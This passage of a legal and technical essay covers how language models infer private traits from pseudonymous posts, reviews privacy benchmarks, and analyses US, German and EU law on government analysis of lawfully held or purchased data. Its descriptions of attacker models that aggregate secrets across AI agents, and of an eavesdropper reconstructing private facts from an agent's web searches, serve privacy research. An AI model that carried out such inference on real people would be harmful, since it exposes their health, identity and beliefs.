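Researchers are reluctant to publish real people's posts next to the private facts those posts reveal. *SPARC* (2026) notes that Staab and colleagues' dataset of 520 Reddit profiles is not public. A common substitute is SynthPAI, which contains more than 7,800 comments that language models wrote while playing invented people.

Synthetic profiles expose nobody, and their creators know the right answers. Their main weakness is that the correlations between traits are invented too. A model that associates night work with men may write profiles in which night workers are men, and another model with the same stereotype will then seem to infer their sex correctly. Synthetic profiles can also leave out real correlations. In *Reading Is Not Leaking*, Al Ameen (2026) wrote a rule that companies registered in Delaware are probably corporations. The rule worked for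 all three of the hand-written companies it applied to but was useless for computer-generated ones, because the generator had chosen each company's place of registration and legal form independently.

*GraphProfiler* (2026), which uses SynthPAI, links each inferred trait to the posts that support it. These links are meant to help users decide which posts to rewrite or delete, but they could also help a researcher check whether a single post would have been enough to infer the trait.

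Some benchmarks compare one source with several. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) gave models either an invented person's text or the text together with images. With the images, the average score for inferring sex rose from 18.5 to 92.9, and for age from 7.2 to 44.0. The study didn't test images alone, so it can't show how much of the gain came from combining the two. A photograph of someone's face may reveal their sex without any text. The text-only score for sex is also oddly low, because random guessing should get about half the answers right. The models may have declined or failed to answer in most of the text-only cases.

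Patil and colleagues' test is better suited to measuring aggregation. It splits each secret across tables held by several AI agents so that no single table reveals it, and an attacking model has to question the agents and combine their answers. The attacker succeeded in more than 60% of the sensitive cases when the agents used only ordinary step-by-step reasoning to decide what to share. Since no single table is enough, nearly all of that success must come from combining answers, with the rest due to lucky guesses. However, the researchers gave the attacker a correct plan for which questions to ask. Someone reading the resident's posts would have to work out for themselves that the greyhound and the tram line matter and that a complaint about the weather does not.

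*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies a more realistic leak. An AI agent answers questions using a company's private documents and the web, while an eavesdropper sees only its web searches. In one example, the agent searches twice for the growth in a grocery company's online traffic in 2020, then for something else involving the figure 15%. No single search connects that figure to the traffic, but an eavesdropper who sees all three can guess that the traffic grew by 15%. A small model, Qwen3-4B, leaked private information in 34.0% of tasks before the researchers trained it to be more careful. This rate counts leaks whether the eavesdropper needed one search or several, so it does not isolate the mosaic effect.

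Another kind of benchmark tests whether anonymized text protects the people it describes. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 531 synthetic online texts, which together mention 1,712 people. The researchers anonymized the texts, then had a model identify each person and infer details such as age, job and nationality. Even when software masked over 90% of the passages containing personal details, it protected as little as 33% of the details from inference.

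Oh and colleagues report both the share of all details protected and the average share protected per person, which can differ widely. Suppose a text reveals ten details about its author and two about her son, and anonymization hides nine of hers and none of his. It protects 75% of the details, but the average per person is only 45%. The researchers found that methods designed to protect one person left the others considerably more exposed. Those methods would be a poor choice for the resident's posts, because the hospital patient may be the child. The benchmark does not show whether the remaining inferences came from one sentence or many.

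### Auditing a public footprint

Al Ameen's paper, published in September 2026, explains why most scores on such benchmarks are hard to interpret. It breaks the usual score into parts:

*score = leakage rate × reading accuracy + lucky guesses*

The leakage rate is the share of the questions that the public record answers. Reading accuracy is the share of those questions that the model gets right. The lucky guess rate is the share of all questions that the model gets right even though the record does not answer them. If a record answers 30% of the questions and a model gets 80% of those right, it scores 24 points. If it also guesses correctly on another 20% of the questions, it scores 44. A model that reads equally well but declines to guess scores 24, so it looks much worse.

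Guessing alone can answer many questions correctly. Al Ameen wrote 97 questions about each of 16 synthetic people, on topics such as health, relationships and daily routine. Always giving the most common answer got 52.7% right without reading any of the data. The same strategy got 26.0% right on questions about 16 synthetic companies, where many of the correct guesses were "no". Company records seldom state that no buyout is planned, so a model that correctly answers "no" to that question has usually learned nothing from them.

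Asking a model to quote its evidence does not solve the problem, because even an exact quotation may not establish the answer. Al Ameen had the models' citations checked for the company questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 54 correct answers with exact quotations, and the quoted text established the answer in 35 of them. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave 98 such answers, and the quoted text established the answer in only 3.

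The paper's auditing tool runs on the owner's computer and uses no language model when it analyses a record. It extracts facts, applies rules to them, and labels each answer as a guess or a conclusion from particular passages. In the main company test, its best-supported answers were right in 42 of the 45 cases the scoring software could settle. The support shows where an answer came from, but not that it is true. When run on Apple's public pages, the tool answered 10 of 128 questions, and one answer wrongly named Apple as its own main competitor.

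Al Ameen added articles stating the facts so that the record would definitely answer the questions. The tool recovered 188 of 235 facts when the articles used wording it had been developed on. When another model rewrote the articles in unfamiliar wording, it recovered 38 of 233, and a later version recovered 64. The first result alone would have greatly overstated how well the tool extracts facts.

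The audit also shows why exposure and aggregation gain need separate measurements. In one experiment, two records stated how many children each synthetic person had, and two stated which email provider they used. Deleting one record of each pair did not protect the information, because the other still gave the answer. Deleting both removed the evidence, although guessing still got 22 of the 32 answers right. The aggregation gain was zero even before any deletion, because either record in a pair was enough on its own.

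Al Ameen acknowledges that the paper can only put bounds on the leakage rate, because nobody has yet checked by hand which questions each record answers. The people and companies are synthetic, and the rules were developed on them. The audit also does not compare whole footprints with single records, but someone could use the tool to do so because it lists the passages behind each supported answer.

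### What a sound test would need

A better test would use real people who volunteer their pseudonymous posts and answer questions about themselves. These volunteers may be less private than most people, so researchers would also need to check the results on a more cautious group. The volunteers' consent doesn't fully cover posts that mention a partner or child, and the simplest solution is to infer nothing about those people. Al Ameen's plan for a future volunteer study would be a good example to follow. The researchers would keep the analysis on a local machine and erase each person's data after the session, which would limit the test to models that can run locally.

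The model should then try to infer each fact under several conditions:

- with no posts, only statistics about the population;
- with the one post that the model itself rates as most revealing;
- with every post except that one;
- with all the posts.

The aggregation gain is the difference between the last condition and the second. The first shows how well guessing works, and the third shows whether deleting the most revealing post would help. Human investigators should do the same tasks in a fixed amount of time. If they do as well as the model, the model has made an existing kind of inference easier, which may still matter, but has not made a new kind possible.

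The researchers should run every condition with web search on and off, because a page that the model finds online adds another item to the data and may state the answer. They should also exclude anyone the model already has information about from training. They can identify these people by giving the model only a name, with search off, and checking whether its answers are better than chance. Wen and Li's results suggest that this would matter most for people with a large online presence. Using posts written after the model finished training also helps, but the model may still recognize someone from its training data.

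The model should be allowed to say it does not know, and should give a probability with each answer. Those probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Testing this requires including people whose posts do not reveal the fact in question. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes a benchmark built for this purpose, which gives a model three facts about an invented user and leaves twelve of the user's other traits unmentioned. Any claim about those twelve goes beyond what the user said. The benchmark also separates claims that follow population statistics from claims with no statistical support.

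Precision also depends on the mix of people tested. If half the volunteers had the illness from the base-rate example, the same model's precision would be 95% instead of 15%. Researchers should therefore recalculate precision for the population in which someone would use the model.

Finally, a test should report the cost of each correct inference, not of each attempt. Lermen and colleagues' agent cost $1 to $4 per person searched, or $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The difference is much larger for rare traits. At 10 cents per person, screening a million people for the 1% condition would cost $100,000, or about $11 for each of the 9,000 correct flags. Checking all 58,500 flagged people to find those 9,000 would take 9,750 hours at ten minutes each. If an agency skipped the checking, 85% of the people on the list it acted on would be wrongly flagged.

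## Does running a model over lawfully held data raise the courts' problem?

An agency that screens a million people's posts may have obtained every one of them lawfully, by reading a public forum or opening its own files. Most of the court decisions so far were about how officials got hold of information, so they do not settle whether officials need permission to analyse it. The case for requiring permission runs as follows:

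1. Facts about a person can together reveal something private that none of them reveals alone.
2. What kept such things private was mostly the cost of gathering and combining the facts, because few of the facts were secret.
3. When technology removes a cost that used to limit the government, the law should restore the lost protection.
4. A language model removes the cost of combining facts, much as GPS removed the cost of following a car.
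5. Officials should therefore need authorization before they run a model over facts about a person, even facts they hold lawfully.

The authorization could be a judge's warrant, a supervisor's approval or a statute that sets conditions. The argument is easier to defend for less demanding kinds of authorization.

The experiments with film ratings support the claim that the whole can reveal more than its parts, but this is true only of some sets of facts. A single remark about a hook turn, for example, was enough to place someone in Melbourne. Officials usually cannot tell which kind of set they have until they run the model. A workable rule therefore has to depend on something they know beforehand, such as where the data came from, what they want to ask or how many people they will ask about.

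### Cost as a protection

The claim about cost is historically accurate. In *Jones*, Alito observed that before computers, tracking a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, so police seldom did it. Reading people's posts also takes a lot of labor. Staab and colleagues needed about 112 hours to label 520 Reddit profiles, or roughly 13 minutes each. At that rate, reading one profile for each of the 8 million people in the resident's city would take about 1.7 million hours, or more than 800 years of full-time work for one person. At the speed they estimated for GPT-4, it would take about 7,200 hours, and an agency can run many copies of a model at once.

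It is less clear that people had any right to the protection, even if they benefited from it. In a 1984 drug case, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished a privacy interest that society recognizes from the "mere expectation" that the authorities will not notice certain facts. In *Reporters Committee*, the Court recognized an interest in practical obscurity, but only as a reason to refuse disclosure under FOIA.

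Unlike the burglar, the resident has nothing unlawful to hide. A model that reads a whole city's posts mostly exposes illnesses, beliefs and family troubles that are none of the government's business, whereas street lamps mostly expose people who are doing something in the street. That is a reason to care about losing the protection people had when surveillance was expensive, but it doesn't establish that the Constitution guarantees that protection.

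### Restoring the balance

The best-known argument for restoring it comes from a critic of the mosaic theory. Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, proposed that judges adjust the rules to keep a steady balance between police power and personal liberty. According to the passage quoted in Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Equilibrium Adjustment and Second Amendment Doctrine* (2020), the Supreme Court generally strengthens Fourth Amendment protection when new technology or social practice makes evidence substantially easier for the government to get, and generally weakens it when evidence becomes substantially harder to get. Cars made evidence harder to get because a suspect could drive it away while an officer looked for a judge, and in 1925 the Court let police search a car without a warrant if they had probable cause.

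According to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr now regards the theory as the Court's "adopted methodology". He cites as proof *Carpenter* and *Riley v. California*, a 2014 decision that police need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone.

Slobogin (2012), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, replied that the theory does not easily explain many of the Court's decisions and does not help with the hardest questions. The resident's posts show why it can be hard to apply. Before the internet, the resident would have complained about the hospital to friends, and police would have needed an informant to hear about it. The forum made those remarks much easier for police to read, but the pseudonym made them harder to connect to anyone. A model then removes most of that anonymity. The theory's answer depends on which year one starts from. Police have gained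 a great deal of power since 1985, so a judge should add legal protection, but since 2015 they have gained it only over pseudonymous writers, who had themselves gained from a recent technology. Kerr's device of imagining a "Year Zero" before any technology existed doesn't help much here, because the practice has no older equivalent.

Someone can also accept the theory and still reject the conclusion about models. A court that wants to restore the balance could restrict what police collect, as the majority did in *Carpenter*, and leave them free to analyze what they have. Kerr's own proposals mostly work this way. The argument for authorization therefore needs a further reason to restrict analysis, and the obvious one is that the agency already has the data, so it is too late to restrict collection.

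The comparison with GPS is also only partly right. Both technologies replace expensive labour with something cheap, and some judges already suspect that this matters. The Congressional Research Service quotes a federal trial judge who wondered whether linking licence-plate images to a larger network, or enhancing them with AI, could make lawful camera use intrusive enough to violate *Carpenter*, and then asked, "But when?" A GPS device, however, creates a new record by logging a car's location every few seconds for people who would otherwise not know it. A model given the resident's posts collects no new data unless it also searches the web.

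### *Kyllo* and whether inference is a search

That difference leads to the most serious objection to the argument, which is that analysis takes nothing from anyone. An officer who has lawfully obtained a document may read it, think about it and compare it with others. If the officer may do this alone, it is hard to see why a computer's help should turn it into a search.

Justices Scalia and Stevens disagreed on this question in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the heat-measuring case that Kagan used in *Chatrie*. A federal agent, William Elliott, suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana at home. In January 1992, Elliott and a colleague pointed a thermal imager at the house from a parked car. The roof over the garage and one side wall were hotter than the rest of the house, so Elliott concluded that Kyllo was using powerful lamps to grow marijuana. A magistrate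 issued a warrant based on the images, tips from informants and utility bills, and agents found more than 100 plants.

Stevens, dissenting for four justices, thought there had been no search before the warrant. The imager recorded only heat that had already left the building, and the agents themselves inferred what was going on inside. He called it "quite absurd" to describe their thought processes as searches. Police had long drawn conclusions from household rubbish, dialled phone numbers and utility records without anyone treating the conclusions as searches.

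Scalia, writing for the majority, took this to mean that police can escape the Fourth Amendment whenever their evidence needs interpreting. Even radar that detects people through walls would then be exempt, because someone has to interpret its signals. He rejected the "novel proposition that inference insulates a search" and cited a 1984 case in which police inferred from a radio beeper that a can of ether was inside a house. The Court had held that monitoring the beeper was a search.

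Stevens answered in a footnote that Scalia had misread him, and said he meant only that an inference cannot itself be a search. Scalia replied in his own footnote that if that was Stevens's point, "we certainly agree", but that it was irrelevant to the case because measuring the heat was the search.

All nine justices therefore accepted that an inference alone is not a search, and the majority added that a search does not stop being one because police must draw inferences from what it reveals. *Carpenter* relied on that second point. The government had argued that its phone records were too imprecise to matter because they placed Carpenter only within a wedge-shaped area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Roberts quoted Scalia's line about inference and noted that the government could combine the records with other information to deduce a detailed log of Carpenter's movements.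 In the Baltimore aerial photography case, the Fourth Circuit likewise relied on what police could deduce from the images.

In both cases, obtaining or opening the data was a search partly because of what could be deduced from it. Neither court held that making those deductions was a separate search. The objection that analysis takes nothing new is therefore strong in current American law, at least for data that officials have lawfully obtained and already read.

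A supporter of the argument could compare the model to the thermal imager. In another footnote, Scalia wrote that the principle depended on whether people could otherwise have perceived the details, not on how intimate the details were. A model that detects a statistical signal too faint for any human reader to notice is somewhat like a device that detects heat no passer-by could feel. This argument is better than one based on speed, but it has two weaknesses. First, *Kyllo* is about the inside of the home, where the Court treats every detail as intimate, whereas the writer chose to publish the posts. Second, Scalia limited the rule, perhaps provisionally, to devices that are "not in general public use", and anyone can now use a chatbot. Stevens thought that limit perverse because an intrusive technology threatens privacy more as it spreads, and language models illustrate his point well.

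### Opening an archive that nobody has read

Officials can hold data without having looked at it. Intelligence and large police databases contain far more than any staff could read, so the first official to see a message may be an officer who searches for it years later. In that situation, it is no longer obvious that officials take nothing new when they analyze data they already hold.

The leading case is *United States v. Hasbajrami*, decided in 2019 by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states. It concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. If an American wrote to one of those foreigners, the agencies got the American's messages too. Agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent US resident, in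 2011 as he tried to board a flight on his way to Pakistan, and he pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. Prosecutors later disclosed that some of their evidence came from Section 702 surveillance.

The court held that the government had lawfully collected his emails along with those of its foreign targets. It also thought that storing them had "little significance" in itself, because agencies had a legitimate reason to monitor the foreigners. But it considered querying the stored messages to be a separate Fourth Amendment event that must itself be reasonable. Querying means searching the messages by a term such as a person's name or email address.

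One of the judges' reasons was that courts already require a new warrant for some searches of lawfully seized things, such as an arrested person's phone. Collection under Section 702 was also enormous, reaching nearly 250 million emails a year by 2011, so analysts may not have read each one when it arrived. Searching such a collection on the chance of finding something about one person seemed to the court more like using a general warrant than returning to an evidence locker. General warrants gave officials open-ended permission to search, and the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent them. The court also worried that an agency might have gathered many separate items about an American, "the sum of which" could resemble what it would have obtained by targeting that person directly. This is close to the mosaic theory, although the judges did not use the name.

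The court did not decide which queries need a warrant, and it suggested that the FBI's review of its own case files might be ordinary police work. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge went further in a 2025 ruling, which the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes as the first to hold that officials presumptively need a warrant to query Section 702 data using an American's details. The government had run its queries over many months and could not explain how getting a warrant would have hindered it. The judge still admitted the evidence because the agents had followed court-approved procedures in good faith. Hasbajrami's second appeal was pending in March 2026.

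Other judges disagree. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees the program, ruled in 2024 that such queries need no warrant and are not separate Fourth Amendment events. Lawfare, a national security law site, wrote that the New York ruling "stands alone". Mike Masnick (2026) reported on the technology site Techdirt that Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, possibly only temporarily. The reasoning about queries still applies to other large archives.

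*Hasbajrami* answers the objection only in part. A query does take something new, because it shows an officer messages that until then had only been stored on a computer. It is more like opening a sealed box than thinking about the contents of an open one. Running a model over a file that detectives have already read is different, because the only new thing they can learn is the conclusion.

### What a person gets to see

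A model can also label or sort everyone's data without showing the results to anyone. In *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2026) offers a way to judge such an operation. He asks how large a search is when software filters a massive database and returns a few hits. One could measure the search by the size of the database, the filter's settings or the list of hits. Kerr chooses mainly the settings, because together with the output they determine what information the scan exposes to human observation, expressly or by implication.

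A search can also reveal something about people it doesn't identify. If police ask Google for every phone near a credit union and receive 19, they also learn that other users' phones were probably somewhere else, which is trivial for most people. But if an agency asks a model who in a city has cancer, the agency learns something about everyone's health. In the earlier example of a condition that affects 1% of a million people, the model leaves 941,500 people unflagged, of whom 1,000 have the condition. The estimated chance that an unflagged person has it therefore falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

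A language model makes Kerr's test harder to apply. A judge can read the setting on a filter for phones within 150 metres, but a model asked to find people who "seem ill" has instructions and no comparable setting, so nobody can say exactly which remarks it will flag. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 student note in the *Texas Law Review*, reports that Kerr set AI queries aside because the technology is a black box, although the abstract of his published article lists them among its applications.

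The note nevertheless builds on Kerr's idea. It describes rules the surveillance court approved in 2023, which let the National Security Agency's software label and organize Section 702 data without this counting as a query. The software could not present information for a person to inspect or make "affirmative use" of it. The note agrees with the surveillance court, and disagrees with *Hasbajrami*, largely because the program's other rules restrict whose messages enter the database and why analysts may look for them.

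The phrase about use matters because a computer can harm someone without showing anybody a file. The court's example was an algorithm that adds an American to a no-fly list. The passenger cannot board, even though no official has read their messages. A test based only on whether a person saw the data would miss this, so the note counts any result that people can observe outside the system, including a passenger being refused boarding.

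Kerr's approach helps decide when analysis matters and how many people it affects, but it doesn't establish that anyone has a right to stop the analysis. If police may lawfully read a public post, exposing its contents to an officer is not a search, however sophisticated the filter that found it. American law would need another rule to cover the resident's posts.

### The German ruling on automated analysis

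On February 16, 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that provisions in the states of Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional, according to its official summary, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). The provisions let police link previously separate databases and search across them, as JURIST's *German constitutional court declares police use of automated data analysis unconstitutional* (2023) explains. Hesse's police were already using such a platform, hessenDATA, which ran on software from the American company Palantir.

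Since a 1983 decision about the national census, German constitutional law has recognized a right to informational self-determination, under which people can in principle decide how others disclose and use their personal data. Using someone's data is an interference, so the state has to justify it even if police collected the data lawfully. In the 2023 judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court therefore did not have to decide whether analysis is a search. It held that automated analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data goes into it.

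The next step in the court's test is to decide how serious the interference is. This depends partly on how police originally got the data. If they bugged a home to prevent a murder, they cannot freely reuse the recordings to look for shoplifters. Analysis is also intrusive in itself, because it can produce new knowledge about people that the separate records did not contain, including something close to a full profile. How intrusive it is depends on the kind and amount of data, on whether the records include bystanders such as witnesses and victims, and on the method. An open-ended search for patterns is more intrusive than checking one name against one list. The court was especially wary of self-learning systems, whose reasoning may be difficult to trace, and it considered a method more intrusive if it tended to make errors or discriminate.

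The more serious the interference, the more the state needs to justify it. Police may use deeply intrusive analysis only to protect particularly important interests, such as life or liberty, and only when specific facts point to a threat, though the threat need not be imminent. DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023) reported this minimum condition as an "identifiable danger". Legislators can allow analysis on weaker grounds if they limit the data and methods enough to make it less intrusive. The Hesse and Hamburg laws, however, let police analyse almost unlimited data by almost any method to prevent serious crimes that might happen at some point. The court struck down Hamburg's provision immediately and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own, with tighter limits in the meantime.

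This ruling comes closer than any American decision to accepting the whole argument. The judges treated a conclusion drawn from lawfully held data as something that can intrude on a person. They asked what the law allowed police to do, which legislators can know in advance, so they did not need to identify the day or the item of data at which the mosaic formed.

The test also has drawbacks. It leaves much to the judgment of legislators and courts, and limits on method may be hard to write for a general-purpose model, because the same system can check a name, summarize a file or speculate about someone's health. The test depends on a right that American courts have not recognized, so a US judge cannot simply borrow it, though Congress or a state legislature could adopt much of it.

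European Union law provides similar protection by restricting the use of data that reveals sensitive traits, even indirectly. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required certain officials to declare their private interests. Under that law, an ethics commission published the names of the officials' partners online, and readers could deduce sexual orientation from the names. The court held that data which reveals a sensitive trait by comparison or deduction gets the same special protection as data that states the trait. In 2024, it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though the buyer is only probably the patient. Both decisions interpret the EU's general data protection rules. A separate law governs police, but it also restricts the use of data that reveals sensitive traits.

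### A patient detective, public posts and wrong answers

A second objection to the argument is that a patient detective could do everything the model does. Scalia rejected a similar point in *Kyllo*. Police might learn how many people live in a house by watching it for a year, but that does not entitle them to break in and count. Scalia's reply works only if the quicker method is objectionable for some other reason, as breaking in is. Running a model is not obviously objectionable in itself, so the detective is a fair comparison when the police are investigating one person. But no detective could have done the same for a whole city, and the argument about cost is about that difference.

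Others will say that the resident's posts were public. Ginsburg's reply in *Maynard* was that no stranger is likely to see the whole. That reply is weaker for posts under a single username, since a stranger may be able to read ten years of them by clicking on the profile. It is stronger when someone has to connect the forum to a dog owners' site and a rescue group's photograph, because the resident never published that connection.

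The same distinction matters in EU law, which lets organizations use sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public". The resident publicly complained about Tuesdays, but it would be hard to argue that doing so also made a cancer diagnosis public.

A wrong inference exposes no secret if the resident is healthy, but it can do more damage than a correct one. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Kerr's 2025 book *The Digital Fourth Amendment*, begins with Randal Reid, whom police arrested on a Georgia highway over purse thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a thief on video.

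Wrong inferences also lead officials to look further. *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) describes a hypothetical algorithm that flags someone who has bought fertilizer and a large truck and has emailed an address in Lebanon. An agent then pulls the person's bank records, purchases, browsing and contacts, and finds that the person is a farmer who was emailing an uncle for advice. The agent has learned a great deal about the farmer because of a wrong inference.

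A judge's approval does not make the model more accurate, however, because the judge asks whether the police have good enough grounds for the search. For protection from errors, people in Reid's position need someone to check the result before anyone acts on it, and a way to challenge it afterwards. The danger of error is at least as good a reason to require those steps as to require permission to run the model.

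### Four cases

The argument that running a model raises the courts' problem is weakest when a detective reads one suspect's public profile and asks a model what it suggests about the person. The model may save the detective about a quarter of an hour, and the detective could have asked a colleague instead. Reading the profile is not a search under *Katz*, and the inference is not a search under *Kyllo*. Requiring a warrant would give the suspect more protection against a model's inference than against the detective's own. Requiring the detective to record a reason seems enough. That takes a minute for one suspect but becomes a burden for someone who wants to look up thousands of people out of curiosity. The case is harder if the detective wants the model to identify the person behind a pseudonym, because that can save many hours and take away anonymity the writer deliberately chose. Requiring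 a supervisor's approval would then be reasonable, although current American law does not require it.

The argument is strongest when an agency asks a model the same question about everyone in a city. No police force could have done this by hand, and officials have reason to suspect almost none of the people whose posts they analyse. The German court would find an interference with everyone's rights, and under Kerr's test a court would consider what the results imply about everyone. Ferguson (2024) wants courts to focus instead on the government's power to rummage through personal data, but would presumably share the concern.

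The Supreme Court held in 1983 that a drug-sniffing dog's sniff is not a search, because it discloses only whether narcotics are present. An agency could claim the same treatment for a model that revealed nothing but crime, but real models make many mistakes when the thing they look for is rare, and what they flag, such as buying fertilizer, is usually lawful. Agencies should therefore get authorization before running a batch, and it should specify the question, the data and what officials may do with the hits. For public posts, this requirement would probably have to come from legislation in the United States, since *Hasbajrami* and *Chatrie* both concerned data that was not public.

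Shopping records differ in how the agency gets them. Suppose it buys a file from a data broker, and a model infers from the purchases that a particular customer is ill. As with John's blood pressure monitor, no entry states the illness. The illness had stayed private partly because inferring it took effort, but also because the customer had revealed the purchases to one shop and not to the public. The argument therefore understates the customer's case.

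American law may still offer the customer less than it offers a phone user. *Miller* left business records largely unprotected, and *Chatrie* did not address data the government buys. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* reports that Kerr would leave such purchases outside the Fourth Amendment. Under the EU court's reasoning, the records could count as health data as soon as someone can deduce an illness from them, even before anyone runs a model. It seems better to protect the records at that stage, because a rule about analysis would apply only after the agency had the file and would not stop the next buyer from getting it.

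Finally, an agency may hold a database that nobody ever queries. Nobody combines the records or learns anything from them, so the argument gives no reason to require authorization to run a model. The Second Circuit gave little weight to storage alone, but it was considering data the government kept for a continuing foreign purpose. It noted that the answer might differ for data seized under a warrant and kept for a domestic prosecution. In Germany, keeping personal data is itself an interference that needs a legal basis. One can also object to the database because of what officials could do with it, and some people read Kagan's remark about a panopticon this way. That is an objection to collecting and keeping the data.

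The answer changes if a model goes through the database overnight and labels each person as probably ill or probably well. Under the surveillance court's approach, this is still processing until somebody inspects or uses a label, so nothing has yet required permission. The argument about effort supports the opposite conclusion, because working out who is ill was the hard part, and once the model has done it, any official with access can look up the answer in a second. An agency that had to justify only the lookup could draw a sensitive conclusion about everyone before it had a reason to look anyone up.

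## Government use of models on bought, public and stored data

A federal official who wanted to know more about the resident of the invented city could buy phone and shopping records from a data broker, read the forum posts, or search files an agency already holds for another purpose. American law has different rules for getting each kind of data, fewer rules for searching the data, and almost none for what a model infers from it.

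| Route | Getting the data | Searching it | Inferring from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought from a broker | No general federal ban. Courts have not decided whether the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant. | Agency policy | No specific rule |
| Gathered from public posts | Not a Fourth Amendment search. The Privacy Act limits some records about speech. | Agency policy | No specific rule |
| Already held | Depends on the law under which the agency first got it | Section 702 has approval rules, and courts disagree about a warrant. For other files, mostly agency policy. | No specific rule |

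The law still limits what an agency may do with a conclusion, even if the last column seems to suggest otherwise. The Constitution forbids officials to punish people for their politics, and someone who loses a benefit because of a wrong inference may be entitled to a hearing. But these protections apply only once the agency acts, and they are little help to a person who never learns that a model was involved.

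### Buying location data

Weather apps, games and coupon apps often ask for a phone's location. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes two ways that location can reach a broker. The broker may pay the app's developer to include the broker's code, or the app may sell advertising space through an automated auction. The auction sends the phone's location and advertising identifier to many potential bidders, who can keep them even if they lose. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has acknowledged that some of the data it bought came from such auctions.

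One broker, Venntel, told government customers that it drew on more than 250 million devices and 15 billion location points a day. Locate X, a tool from the company Babel Street, lets a user draw a shape on a map, list the phones that entered it, and see where each one went before and after. Police needed a warrant and Google's cooperation to get two hours of similar data about Okello Chatrie.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars phone and email companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, so officials need a subpoena, a court order or a warrant. The act does not cover data brokers, which hardly existed in 1986. A company that cannot sell records to an agency can therefore sell them to a broker, which can resell them to the agency. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group that Resch quotes, describes such data as "effectively laundered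 through a middleman".

In January 2022, a panel of advisers to the intelligence agencies reported to the Director of National Intelligence that commercially available information now covers nearly everyone. Much of it, the panel said, is of a kind that agencies could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person, if at all. The panel considered the information valuable for intelligence work, but warned that buyers can often identify people in data sold without names by combining it with other data they have bought. This is the kind of aggregation that the mosaic theory describes. The panel recommended that the agencies start by finding out what data they were buying.

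The director's office issued a policy in May 2024 with stricter rules for "sensitive" purchases, which include large collections of Americans' personal details and data on matters such as health, religion or political opinions. Agencies must record why they want the data and where it came from, and add safeguards such as limits on who may search it. The policy does not require a warrant, and a later director can change it. It does not cover CBP or Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which are not members of the intelligence community.

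Consumer law has a similar gap. In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission accused Venntel and its parent company of unlawfully selling sensitive location data, such as records of visits to churches and clinics. The resulting order restricts those sales but makes exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

### Does *Chatrie* reach a purchase?

The Supreme Court did not discuss buying data in *Chatrie*. Kagan wrote in her introduction that police intrude on a protected interest when they "demand" location records. Elsewhere she wrote that police conduct a search when they "acquire" or "access" the records, and an agency that buys records does both.

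A government lawyer would emphasise that police may ordinarily accept what a company chooses to give them. Resch reports a counterargument from Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, who says nobody would call it constitutional if police paid a landlord $100 for a spare key and walked into a tenant's home. The Supreme Court's 1961 ruling that a landlord cannot consent to a search on a tenant's behalf supports him on that example. But brokers routinely sell location data to advertisers, while landlords do not sell access to their tenants' homes, so the comparison works only if the records are still private after those sales.

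A possible defence of the purchases is that police may buy whatever the public can buy, but it is unclear whether the public can buy this data. Most people have no way to order a month of a neighbour's movements, and the largest tools are aimed at governments and companies. However, in 2024 an investigator for a privacy company got trial access to Locate X and used it to follow one phone from an abortion clinic to a house and another from a parking lot reserved for jurors. This shows how invasive the tool can be, but it also supports the defence by suggesting that private buyers can get access.

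Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, make a better argument from Kagan's conclusion that ordinary phone use does not count as sharing private information. Someone whose flashlight app secretly sells their location has shared it even less willingly than someone who turned on Google's Location History, so it would be odd if the government could avoid the rule by buying the data.

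Parts of *Chatrie* apply less well to purchased data. Unlike Location History, a broker's file is not a journal that people consult, and they usually cannot edit or delete it in practice. The first difference cannot be decisive, however, because phone users did not consult the tower records in *Carpenter* either.

ICE also argued, in a heavily redacted legal memo that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained, that purchased data differs from the records in *Carpenter* because it comes with an advertising identifier instead of a name or phone number. This argument is weak. Resch cites a 2013 study in which four points in time and space were enough to single out 95% of people in a dataset of 1.5 million. Kagan also described the first two steps of the *Chatrie* warrant as steps in a search, even though Google left out the names in both.

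The Court's reasoning therefore favours requiring a warrant to buy phone-location records, though its holding does not require one. The reasoning gives much less support for requiring one for the shopping records of the customer whose illness a model inferred, because *Miller* has not been overruled.

A court may not settle the question soon. Resch found no decision that directly addresses it, and secrecy is one reason. Publicly reported terms for Locate X forbid customers from citing its data in court or using it as the basis for a warrant. An agent can use the data to find a suspect and then rebuild the case from interviews and ordinary surveillance, and a defendant who never learns of the purchase cannot challenge it.

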